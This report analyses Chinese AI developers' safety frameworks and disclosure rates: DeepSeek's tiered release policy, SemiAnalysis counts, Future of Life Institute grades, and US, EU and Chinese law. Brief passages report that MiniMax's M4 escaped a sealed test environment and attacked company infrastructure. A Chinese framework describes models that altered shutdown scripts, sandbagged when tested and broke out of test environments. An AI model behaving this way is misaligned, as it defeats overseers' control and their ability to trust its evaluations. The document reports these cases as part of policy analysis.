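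DeepSeek's scheme is stricter than the American ones in one respect. If every model were harmless, the best open-weight one would still be L2 and need the committee's approval, while under a fixed threshold it would need nothing special. The tier depends on how a model compares with its rivals, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is when the whole field is very weak or very strong.

### The five questions applied

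1. **Whom does it bind?** Only DeepSeek. The policy describes the whole life of a model, but the tiers apply to candidates for release. A model that DeepSeek used only inside the company would have no tier, although loss of control could begin there, as the Hugging Face incident suggests.
2. **What triggers action?** A comparison with other models, made by DeepSeek's own experts, and at L2 and L3 a red-line analysis as well.
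3. **What action follows?** Anything from an ordinary assessment to a refusal to publish. The tiers do not require a halt in training, whereas OpenAI's "Critical" threshold extends its safeguards to models still in development.
4. **What evidence does DeepSeek show?** A model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. The card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluations, and give the reasons for the release.
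5. **Who outside the firm checks it?** Nobody is obliged to. DeepSeek promises to summarise outside results but leaves open how often it will commission them.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek also requires the people who test a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This separation is useful, but the committee that makes the decision includes people whose job is to release products. OpenAI's leadership is in a similar position, though a committee of its board oversees the outcome.

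The policy has no numerical limits, so an outsider can't calculate which tier a model belongs in, and two honest experts could disagree about whether a model has matched a rival at persuasion. American frameworks are not much better here, since Anthropic's thresholds are descriptions too. But Anthropic publishes scores and argues from them at length, so readers can at least see where they disagree with it.

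DeepSeek also does not promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin. This omission is more serious, because the margin alone determines whether DeepSeek may release an L3 model. Some of the analysis would help attackers and should stay private. A redacted version, like Anthropic's risk reports, would still let a foreign government see whether DeepSeek had considered the obvious dangers.

In early December 2026 the policy had no record of use. 程 considers the text a starting point and asks whether DeepSeek will keep up the tests without guardrails, how it will quantify the margin, and whether it can contain problems that appear after release. The promised statement in the model card will be the easiest to check. DeepSeek's next general-purpose model should have one, and readers will be able to see whether DeepSeek gives reasons or only asserts that the model passed.

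### What other Chinese developers have published

Another Chinese company, Moonshot, limited a release for safety reasons before DeepSeek did. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced on 24 October 2026 that it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of that version. Reducing a model's abilities is one of the few precautions that can still work after users download the model, provided they can't easily train the missing skills back in. Moonshot had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese ones, so the lack of a signature is a poor guide to whether a company will take precautions.

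MiniMax has gone further. On 20 November it published research on MIM, an internal model that finds weaknesses in encryption. According to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, MIM turned theoretical attacks on several encryption schemes into practical ones and solved 55 previously unsolved instances, out of 94, in a public code-breaking challenge. MiniMax stresses that the schemes, which came from competitions and research, do not include the standards that protect most internet traffic. The company published the attack code but did not release the model's weights or offer an API. Qualified researchers can request access by email.

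In early December MiniMax launched M4, its new flagship. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax withheld some of the model's abilities from the general release and will provide them only to a limited set of approved research institutions in China. During training and tests, M4 showed it could break published encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks and find serious unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It could also combine flaws to escape from a sealed test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its internal security as a result.

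TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a software directory entry based largely on the company's launch page, states that MiniMax will publish the model's weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which the company hopes to finish within weeks. The entry calls the restricted version a separate "Cyber" edition. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with Fable and Mythos. Only Chinese institutions qualify for MiniMax's restricted version, so a laboratory in Washington could test the public M4 but not the abilities that worried its developer.

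M4 also shows how abilities might move between DeepSeek's tiers. MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it tested. If the published weights confirm this, they will raise the standard DeepSeek measures its next model against, and some abilities that would have been L2 in November will be L1. The standard should rise less for cyberattacks, because MiniMax was cautious and made the public version of M4 weaker there. DeepSeek's own requirements for cyberattacks should therefore stay strict for longer.

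MiniMax and Moonshot have announced decisions about particular models. Outsiders can't tell from these what level of hacking ability would lead either company to restrict its next model, or who would decide. A framework is supposed to specify both in advance. MiniMax promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments, and good judgement about M4 does not replace it.

The evidence on the remaining large developers is thinner:

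- Zhipu still had no published framework in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.
- Alibaba, besides the internal red lines that CAICT cites, has reportedly disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse of its models, according to Ma.
- Tencent has reportedly done the same, and Ma gives no details for either company.
- ByteDance does not appear in Ma's account. A newspaper's short list of examples is no evidence that a company has published nothing.

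ChinaTechNews repeats a description of DeepSeek's policy as China's first on frontier AI risks "tailored specifically to open-weight distribution". That may well be right. Checking whether it is China's first frontier AI risk policy of any kind would require searching every Chinese developer's website, in Chinese, for documents that may not use the word "framework".

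## Counting disclosures without being misled

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that nine leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of their models. This figure is easy to misread. Counting companies or flagship models instead of releases would give a very different number, and none of these numbers means much without an American figure for comparison.

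### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. It found safety test results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, and nine of those 31 had such results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story.

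SecurityLab, a Russian computer security site, explains in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) that a disclosure qualified only if it was a concrete published result for a particular version of a model, covering harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. A pledge or a safety framework would not count, however good it was.

The 31 and the 813 add up to 844, which leaves 13 of the 857 releases that the press accounts do not explain. Most likely their developers published something about safety that contained no test results, or that SemiAnalysis could not match to one version. Of the 31, nine had results by launch and 16 got them later, which leaves six, perhaps with no clear date. Neither gap changes the overall result. Even if all 13 counted as full disclosures, the share would rise only to 5.1%.

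Of the nine launch documents, only four described how safely the model behaved, and three covered abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. For a reader interested in severe risks, the relevant figure is therefore three releases out of 857, or about 0.4%. The launch document for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of such abilities.

A SecurityLab headline announced that China had thrown out the safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. The count of disclosures does not support that claim, but it does support the article itself, which is more careful and notes that a missing publication does not prove that a developer ran no internal tests. China Economic Review gives the same caution.

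Neither account ranks the nine firms. The best hint comes from the Future of Life Institute, which in July called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited Alibaba with disclosing more than others about how likely its models are to misbehave.

The sample also contains no American developer. OpenAI's promise to publish its findings covers only frontier releases, and Google and Meta have released many small open-weight models, so an American figure calculated by the same rules would fall well short of 100%. It would probably still be far above the Chinese figure of 3.6%, but it is unknown, so it would be misleading to quote the Chinese figure as if it showed the gap between the two countries.

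### Why there are so many releases

Nine companies made 857 releases in less than six years, which is one every two or three days across the group. No company trains a new flagship model at that pace. Developers of open-weight models usually publish each model in several sizes, and each size in several forms, such as a raw version, a version trained to follow instructions, and compressed copies for cheaper computers. Each of these can be counted as a separate release.

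A hypothetical developer publishes a model in six sizes, each in a raw and an instruction-trained form. It tests the largest instruction-trained version thoroughly and publishes the results. It has then disclosed results for one of its 12 releases, or 8%, but for 100% of its model families. A developer of closed models that did the same testing but sold access to only two models would have disclosed results for 50% of its releases.

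Counting variants separately also lets one company dominate an average. In July 2025 CAICT published safety evaluations of 15 models from three firms. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that nine were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, four were Zhipu's and two were DeepSeek's. An average over all 15 would mostly reflect Alibaba's models.

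It is better to count model families and note which version the developer tested than to ignore variants altogether. Extra training can weaken a model's refusals, so a good result for the main version is only weak evidence about a version later adapted for writing code. Guardrails can also change the result, as they did in Concordia AI's shutdown test.

SemiAnalysis's totals allow a rough check of how much the variants could matter. The table uses two invented assumptions, that only one release in five, or one in ten, was a main model, and that every published result was for a main model. The second assumption is as generous to the companies as possible.

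| Share of releases that are main models | Number of main models | Result at any time | Result by launch | Cyber or biological tests by launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 857 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| One in five | 171 | 18% | 5% | 2% |
| One in ten | 86 | 36% | 10% | 3% |

The choice of denominator could raise the headline figure tenfold. But even on the most favorable assumption, nine in ten main models had no published safety results at launch, and hardly any had results on severe risks.

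### Recent models and late papers

A count that begins in 2021 includes years when American companies published little of this kind either, since their first safety frameworks date from late 2023. Counting only recent models would be fairer. The closest published figure is for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and mostly date from late 2024 or later.

Reasoning models are about twice as likely as the average release to have published test results, 7% against 3.6%, although SecurityLab calls them the most noticeable gap because 93% of them have none. The 7% rate is still very low, but the difference points to some improvement, or at least to more care with the models that matter most.

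The date of a count also affects its result. Among the 16 models whose results came after release, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349, so an analyst who checks only on launch day will miss all of these results. The newest models in any count also look worse than they should, because their developers have had less time to publish. For example, a model released on 15 September had been out for less than four weeks when Reuters reported the findings on 9 October.

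A simple count of disclosures gives an informative report the same weight as a single table of refusal rates. Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in late November 2026, more than three months after the model's release if the number in the model's name is a date. The assessment is among the most informative documents on severe risks in any Chinese model, but adding it to the count would raise the total only from 31 to 32, and the share from 3.6% to 3.7%.

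The second case is R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. A paper about it appeared in *Nature* that September, with a long supplement that included safety tests. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) used the supplement when it graded DeepSeek for its December 2025 transparency index. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also draws on a disclosure page on the company's website. Anyone who assessed R1 only in the month of its release would not have had the safety results in the supplement.

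Stanford's index, however, measures a much broader kind of transparency. One entry covers the origin of DeepSeek's training data. The company disclosed that some web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training. The graders replied that DeepSeek had not made clear which material it had itself collected from the web and which came from existing datasets. Such information is useful to someone studying copyright or the copying of American models, but a company could score well on it while publishing nothing about weapons.

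### Grading companies instead of models

The Future of Life Institute avoids the problem of variants by giving each company one entry. Its summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gather public evidence and send each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F against absolute standards, in the domains they know about. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

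In the December 2025 edition, which used evidence up to 8 November, the Future of Life Institute concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The table gives the overall grades from both editions, the July 2026 score out of 4.3, and the July grades in the three domains closest to disclosure.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
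|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

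The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute still calls the score a C+ in one place in its text.

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one grade. But Anthropic is two full grades above xAI, a wider gap than the one between the national averages. xAI has published a safety framework but ranks below Zhipu and Alibaba, which had none. The institute describes inadequate safety as "a global problem, not a regional one".

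The risk assessment column comes closest to a count of flagship models alone, because it covers only each company's current flagship. Its grades are based on tests that companies carried out rather than tests they promised. All three Chinese companies still get an F, even with no minor variants to enlarge the denominator. The gap in published testing is therefore real and not a by-product of how SemiAnalysis counts releases.

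Grades can also reflect how much a developer tested, which a count of releases can't. The entry for GPT-5 in the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least six kinds of biological test, from answering questions on each stage of creating a threat to correcting mistakes in laboratory work. A count like SemiAnalysis's would give GPT-5 a score of one, the same as a model with a single published privacy test.

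Counting one entry per firm can also mislead, because when there are few firms, a single one can change the percentage sharply. In June 2026, all five American companies in the index had a published safety framework and none of the three Chinese companies did. When DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December, the Chinese share rose from zero to 33% in a day. SemiAnalysis's figure would not have changed, because it counts test results rather than frameworks. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, which lists products that carry out tasks for their users, the Chinese share is 20%, since one of the five agents from developers incorporated in China had a safety framework.

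The choice of firms also affects the count. The Future of Life Institute selects companies mainly by their position on a public leaderboard, and its index omits six of SemiAnalysis's nine developers, including Moonshot and MiniMax, which have since restricted models because of the models' hacking abilities. DeepSeek was outside the top ten when the institute made its selection in April 2026, but the institute kept it for one more edition. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection date.

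### Whose practice sets the standard?

A Chinese company could object that the index rewards American and European habits. Under information sharing, the Future of Life Institute has five indicators for voluntary cooperation:

- reporting to a process run by the G7, to which China does not belong;
- signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI;
- keeping the Seoul commitments;
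- answering the institute's own survey;
- endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

The Chinese industry commitments are not on the list. In the governance domain, three of the four indicators concern whistleblowers, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Companies that ignore the survey fail the indicator for answering it and give up the chance to fill gaps in the public record. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that answered, and xAI and Mistral did not.

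The institute has a reasonable reply. It gives its reviewers a short account of Chinese law, technical standards and policy guidance for each domain, so that they do not judge Chinese firms by Western assumptions about self-regulation. It gives them similar accounts of the EU code and American state laws. It also applies the same search rules to every company, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. Reviewers gave companies without a framework some credit for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic".

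In December the Future of Life Institute found that Chinese rules gave Chinese firms a stronger baseline than Western firms had on some indicators. By July it was treating this almost as a reason to discount the ratings, writing that those of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership".

This argument has some merit, because a company that only does what the law requires may do nothing about dangers the law doesn't cover. But the institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. If legal pressure counts against a Chinese document, it should also count against an American one. It hardly matters to the public whether a company ran a test out of conscience or because a regulator asked.

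The July recommendations also give Chinese companies some grounds for complaint. All three companies received the same three recommendations, word for word. One is to set up a whistleblower policy "even absent reported incidents", although reviewers elsewhere in the index cite documented retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba.

None of this would raise an F for risk assessment to a C. Its indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers, are not uniquely American. Version 1.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework also bases release decisions on what a model can do. Criticism of the criteria is strongest for information sharing and governance, and weakest for the tests.

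### Long documents and Chinese documents

An American system card can run to hundreds of pages without being thorough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found three omissions that a page count would not reveal. No company had run human uplift trials, controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do harm, for the flagship models in the July index. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Companies also said little about the risks of using a model internally before its release. Only OpenAI explained how its outside tests related to internal use, and it disclosed that the tests had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

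Searching only in English causes the opposite error, because it misses short but important documents. DeepSeek calls its text a 管理政策 ("management policy"), so even a Chinese search for titles containing "framework" (框架) would miss it. CAICT's tests show that searching in Chinese is necessary but may not be enough. CAICT rated nine of the 15 models as medium risk, three as low and one as "controllable", but ChinAI notes that most of the reported results are anonymous, so a reader who finds the tests still can't match most results to models. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, anonymous results would not be counted.

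That rule is sensible for learning about a particular model, but less suitable for estimating how much testing goes on in China, where some testing is evidently not tied to a named model. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a related problem. Companies control what they disclose, so poor transparency and poor practice are hard to tell apart. The institute cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true, which favours firms that publish a lot.

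### How to make a fair count

1. Choose one kind of document. Frameworks, developers' test results and outside evaluations answer different questions, so give each its own total.
2. Pick comparable firms in both countries and the same dates. A start in January 2024 would leave out the years before frameworks became common.
3. Group variants into families. Record which version the developer tested, and whether its guardrails were on.
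4. Search in both languages, using each company's Chinese name and its registered name. Useful terms include 模型卡 (model card), 技术报告 (technical report), 安全评估 (safety assessment) and 系统性风险 (systemic risk). Look at the developer's website, the page where users download the weights, and scientific journals.
5. Date every result, and give separate totals for launch day, three months and one year. Leave models less than a year old out of the one-year total. The longest delay that SemiAnalysis found was 349 days, so a year should catch nearly everything.
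6. For each severe risk, note whether the document gives a result and enough about the method for an expert to dispute it. Ignore the number of pages.
7. Publish the raw numbers for both countries, by family and by firm, with a link to every document. Send each company its own entry first and give it time to point out anything missing.
8. Where the search finds nothing, write "no published result found". "Untested" is a claim about what happened inside the company, and a search of public documents can't support it.

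## Why a safety document may be missing

A search may end in "no published result found" for several reasons. The developer may never have tested the model. It may have tested it and kept the results private, or shown them only to a regulator. It may have thought the model too weak to be dangerous, lacked the staff or computing power to test it, or seen no benefit in publishing. A foreign government needs to know which reason applies, because a firm can share results only if it ran the test.

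The explanations can overlap, but each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| No test | Former staff recall none; outsiders quickly find faults that any test would have caught |
| A private test | Leaks, late papers, or changes to a model that make sense only if somebody had measured it |
| Results went to a regulator | A rule that requires this particular test, and silence from every firm under the rule |
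| The model seemed too weak | Silence about small models, and publication once a firm catches up with the leaders |
| Too few staff or computers | Small firms silent, large ones not; new safety teams followed by new documents |
| No reward | Firms publish when a law, a customer or a journal demands it, and otherwise don't |

Some developers outside China have also not published promised safety documents. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the 20 Seoul signatories have not published the framework they promised, and that only three of those eight are Chinese.

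### An invented example

How strongly a missing safety document suggests that a developer didn't test depends on how often developers that do test publish nothing. As an invented example, suppose two countries have 100 developers each. In both, half the developers test for some danger, and those that don't test never publish. In country A, where publishing is unusual, 60% of the developers that test publish nothing. In country B, where publishing is customary, only 10% publish nothing.

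| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that tested | 50 | 50 |
| Testers that stay silent | 30 | 5 |
| Developers that did not test, all silent | 50 | 50 |
| All silent developers | 80 | 55 |
| Chance that a silent developer tested | 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% | 5 ÷ 55 = about 9% |

Before looking for a document, an analyst would estimate a 50% chance that any given developer had tested. Finding no document lowers that estimate to 37.5% in country A and to about 9% in country B. In country A, where publishing is not customary, a missing document is therefore weaker evidence that the developer did not test.

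In general, if *t* is the share of developers that test and *s* is the share of testers that stay silent, the chance that a silent developer tested is *ts* ÷ (*ts* + 1 − *t*). This chance depends heavily on *t*. If 80% of the developers in country A tested, the chance that a silent one did would be 71%, but if only 20% tested, it would be 13%. An analyst's conclusion about silent Chinese firms will therefore mostly reflect what the analyst already believed about whether Chinese firms test.

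A low rate of publication could mean that few firms test or that few testers publish, and counts of disclosures can't show which. A 37.5% chance that a silent firm has run tests isn't reassuring either, since firms may be most likely to withhold bad results. Suppose 10 of the 50 testers in country A found something alarming, and all 10 are among the 30 that did not publish. One in three silent testers would then have an alarming result, compared with one in five of all testers.

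### What American and European law requires

Law can change *s* directly, and it has begun to in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

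California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out what these large developers must publish, chiefly a safety framework that they must also follow. The framework must describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic's explanations of such changes, once voluntary, are now required by law.

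California law also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played with each new frontier model, which it can do in a system card. System cards were voluntary in 2024, but by late 2026 they are partly legal filings, so American officials have less reason to cite a recent one as proof of a company's good character.

The law leaves a good deal to the companies. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach", and the law prescribes no test and no acceptable level of risk. A developer could comply by describing a lax method and following it. It may redact a document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, though it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow. False statements about compliance are unlawful unless the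 developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Zhang and colleagues report that the maximum penalty is $1 million, which is not much for a company the size of OpenAI.

Developers report some results only to the state government. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This may partly explain why outsiders find so little to read on the subject. A Chinese analyst who finds nothing about internal use in a system card therefore cannot conclude that the developer did not assess it.

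*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, presents the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework has to be.

New York's RAISE Act does not yet require anyone to publish anything, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, the amendment copied California's framework requirements, including the definition of "catastrophic risk", and added a similar report for each model. New York's penalties for repeat offenders are higher than California's, at up to $3 million. The act applies to models "developed, deployed,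 or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it might also cover a sufficiently large Chinese developer.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a law of the same kind. But the state laws may not last. In June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If it passed, how much American firms had to publish would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws.

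The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and a developer that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies. The code adds several things to the Californian duties:

- Developers must consider harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- They must define tiers of risk, at least one of them beyond any current model, and estimate when they might get there.
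- They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

Much of this information is for European officials, so readers in Beijing or Washington will see less of it than they might expect from the rules.

European law may also help explain why DeepSeek published its policy. The policy's four risk areas match the code's almost exactly, apart from radiological and nuclear weapons, and it uses the European term "systemic risk". This evidence is circumstantial, because DeepSeek could also have used the Shanghai framework as a model. But a company that wants European customers has a reason to write a document European officials will recognise.

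American developers published their first safety frameworks more than two years before SB 53 took effect, so law can't explain why they started. It better explains why the documents grew longer as legal deadlines neared, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that they sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides.

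### What Chinese law requires

Chinese developers also face binding rules, and had to show their models to the state before American developers did. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. It must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

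The national standard with the 31 risks, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into tests. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that the Cyberspace Administration, which issued the standard, is directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department. That helps explain why so many of the tests concern what a model may say.

| Rule or guidance | Status | What it asks of a developer | What a foreigner can read |
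|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services, 2023 | Binding | Register the model and pass an assessment | Lists of registered services, without the assessments |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended | Test content, fairness, rights and reliability | The standard, without results |
| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Binding | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata | The labels |
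| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity; monitor, respond and review | The guidelines, without incident reports |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Voluntary | Consider a wide range of risks, including weapons and loss of control | The framework, with nothing from individual firms |

A foreigner can thus read nearly all the rules but almost none of what firms submit under them. Regulators in Beijing surely hold some of the missing safety results, but probably not the ones an American official wants. Zhang and colleagues write that the required tests "primarily target content-level and security-related harms", so a developer could pass without ever checking whether its model helps someone make a pathogen. The registration rule also applies to services for the public, so MiniMax's code-breaking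 model MIM, which the company kept internal, would presumably not need to register.

Framework 2.0 covers much more of the same ground as the American documents. It addresses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and grades risks by a system's use, scale and level of intelligence. It is weaker on remedies. It warns that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, and proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from open models, an answer the Carnegie Endowment found unsatisfying.

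Version 3.0 replaced it in September 2026. In a boxed section, TC260 describes models that altered shutdown scripts, deliberately scored lower when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of test environments into real systems. TC260 also calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks. The state's guidance therefore covers risks that its compulsory tests do not. Chinese regulators sometimes make guidance mandatory later, so firms may eventually have to test for these risks.

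CAICT's state-backed safety benchmark covered topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported results only for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, according to ChinAI. CAICT may have run the other tests without publishing the results, or it may not have run them that quarter. It also rated two of the 15 models in its 2025 tests as high risk, but left most of the 15 unnamed.

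### Which explanation fits Chinese developers

Some evidence suggests that many firms did not test. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents. According to that comparison, Chinese laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. The survey is weaker evidence, for the reason the invented example shows.

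Some developers also test their models without publishing the results. DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation reportedly covered self-replication and cyberattacks. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it almost certainly measured them.

It was reasonable in 2023 to think that Chinese models were too weak to matter, but that view is now hard to defend for flagship models. *Red Lines* (2026), an American paper on the threat from Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable capabilities" in June 2026. The paper argues that the threat is serious, so it could overstate those capabilities, but MiniMax's account of M4 supports the same conclusion. Weakness is still a good reason not to run a biology test on a compressed copy of a small model.

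A related explanation is that firms take the models seriously but consider some of the dangers remote. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Companies that follow the state's priorities had little reason to publish a safety document quickly.

The best testimony about resources comes from Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, who said on a podcast that the race to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety work and that most computing power went to training models. *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism* reports the remark, but it is a poor source, published by tech360.tv, a Singapore site that uses AI to help present its stories. The podcast itself would be a better source. The remark is at least plausible,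 and ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia AI reported in October 2026, suggests that even a very large company had room to add staff.

The main reason is probably that developers are not rewarded for publishing. DeepSeek released its safety results for R1 with a paper in a scientific journal, and 18 companies described their safety practices when CAICT asked them to. Without such a prompt, a Chinese developer gains little from admitting that its model can help a hacker, and papers like *Red Lines* can quote the admission. American firms risk the same embarrassment, but California now requires the largest of them to publish.

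If this is right, new demands from customers or regulators should produce documents fairly quickly, at least from firms that already test. If the main cause is a lack of testing, the first documents will come late and contain little.

### The "Western lens"

In February 2026, shortly before a wave of new models for the Lunar New Year, Chinese industry insiders argued that Chinese companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and that foreigners should not judge them through a Western lens. *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, reported their comments.

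Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators do reward European and American habits, so complaints about its grading have some merit. Chinese regulators also have their own priorities. The industry ministry's safety benchmark for large models was still being developed in July 2026, and the stated concerns behind it included data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). A firm that worked hard on both problems could fairly resent a report that gave it no credit for that work.

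A different idea of safety doesn't explain why Chinese firms publish so few safety results. If it did, they would probably publish plenty on the dangers they do care about. SemiAnalysis would have counted those results, since its rules covered much of what China's registration process tests for, but it found very few.

Concern about severe risks is also increasingly difficult to describe as Western. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark on 10 February, within about a week of the insiders' comments. By September, Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. DeepSeek's own policy followed in December. Tu's explanation, that the computers were busy training models, is not cultural either.

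The insiders' argument is strongest on political speech and the proper role of the state, where the two countries disagree about what counts as harm, and much weaker on engineered viruses. A Chinese company may have good reasons to test for that risk differently, but foreigners can't judge whether the difference matters until the company shows them the test.

### A proposal to require Chinese frameworks

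As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers of the most capable models maintain safety frameworks, as part of the country's system for managing emergencies. Their paper dates from November 2025, and they presented a revised version at a conference in June 2026.

The system already has a place for AI. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. The Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues fit the work of an AI developer into each:

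1. Prevention and preparedness: the developer sets capability thresholds in advance, with the safeguards it will apply at each one.
2. Monitoring and early warning: it tests its models regularly against the thresholds and watches for suspicious use.
3. Response and rescue: it restricts access to a dangerous model, repairs it and reports to the authorities.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: it investigates what went wrong without assigning blame, and revises the framework.

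Frameworks belong mainly to the first two phases. The researchers compare them to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

Much of this seems practical. Regulators already assess public services before release, and the 2025 standard has numerical pass marks, so a test of whether a model helps users with pathogens would add to a procedure they already use. The researchers also argue that voluntary promises are fragile, and cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause. Framework 3.0 uses similar language about risk warning and emergency response, but it is voluntary guidance, so it can't oblige a company to write a framework.

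The third phase fits poorly with the Chinese practice of publishing model weights, because nobody can restrict access to them afterward. Oversight of open-weight models would depend almost entirely on the tests before release, and regulators would need enough expertise to know when a test was too easy.

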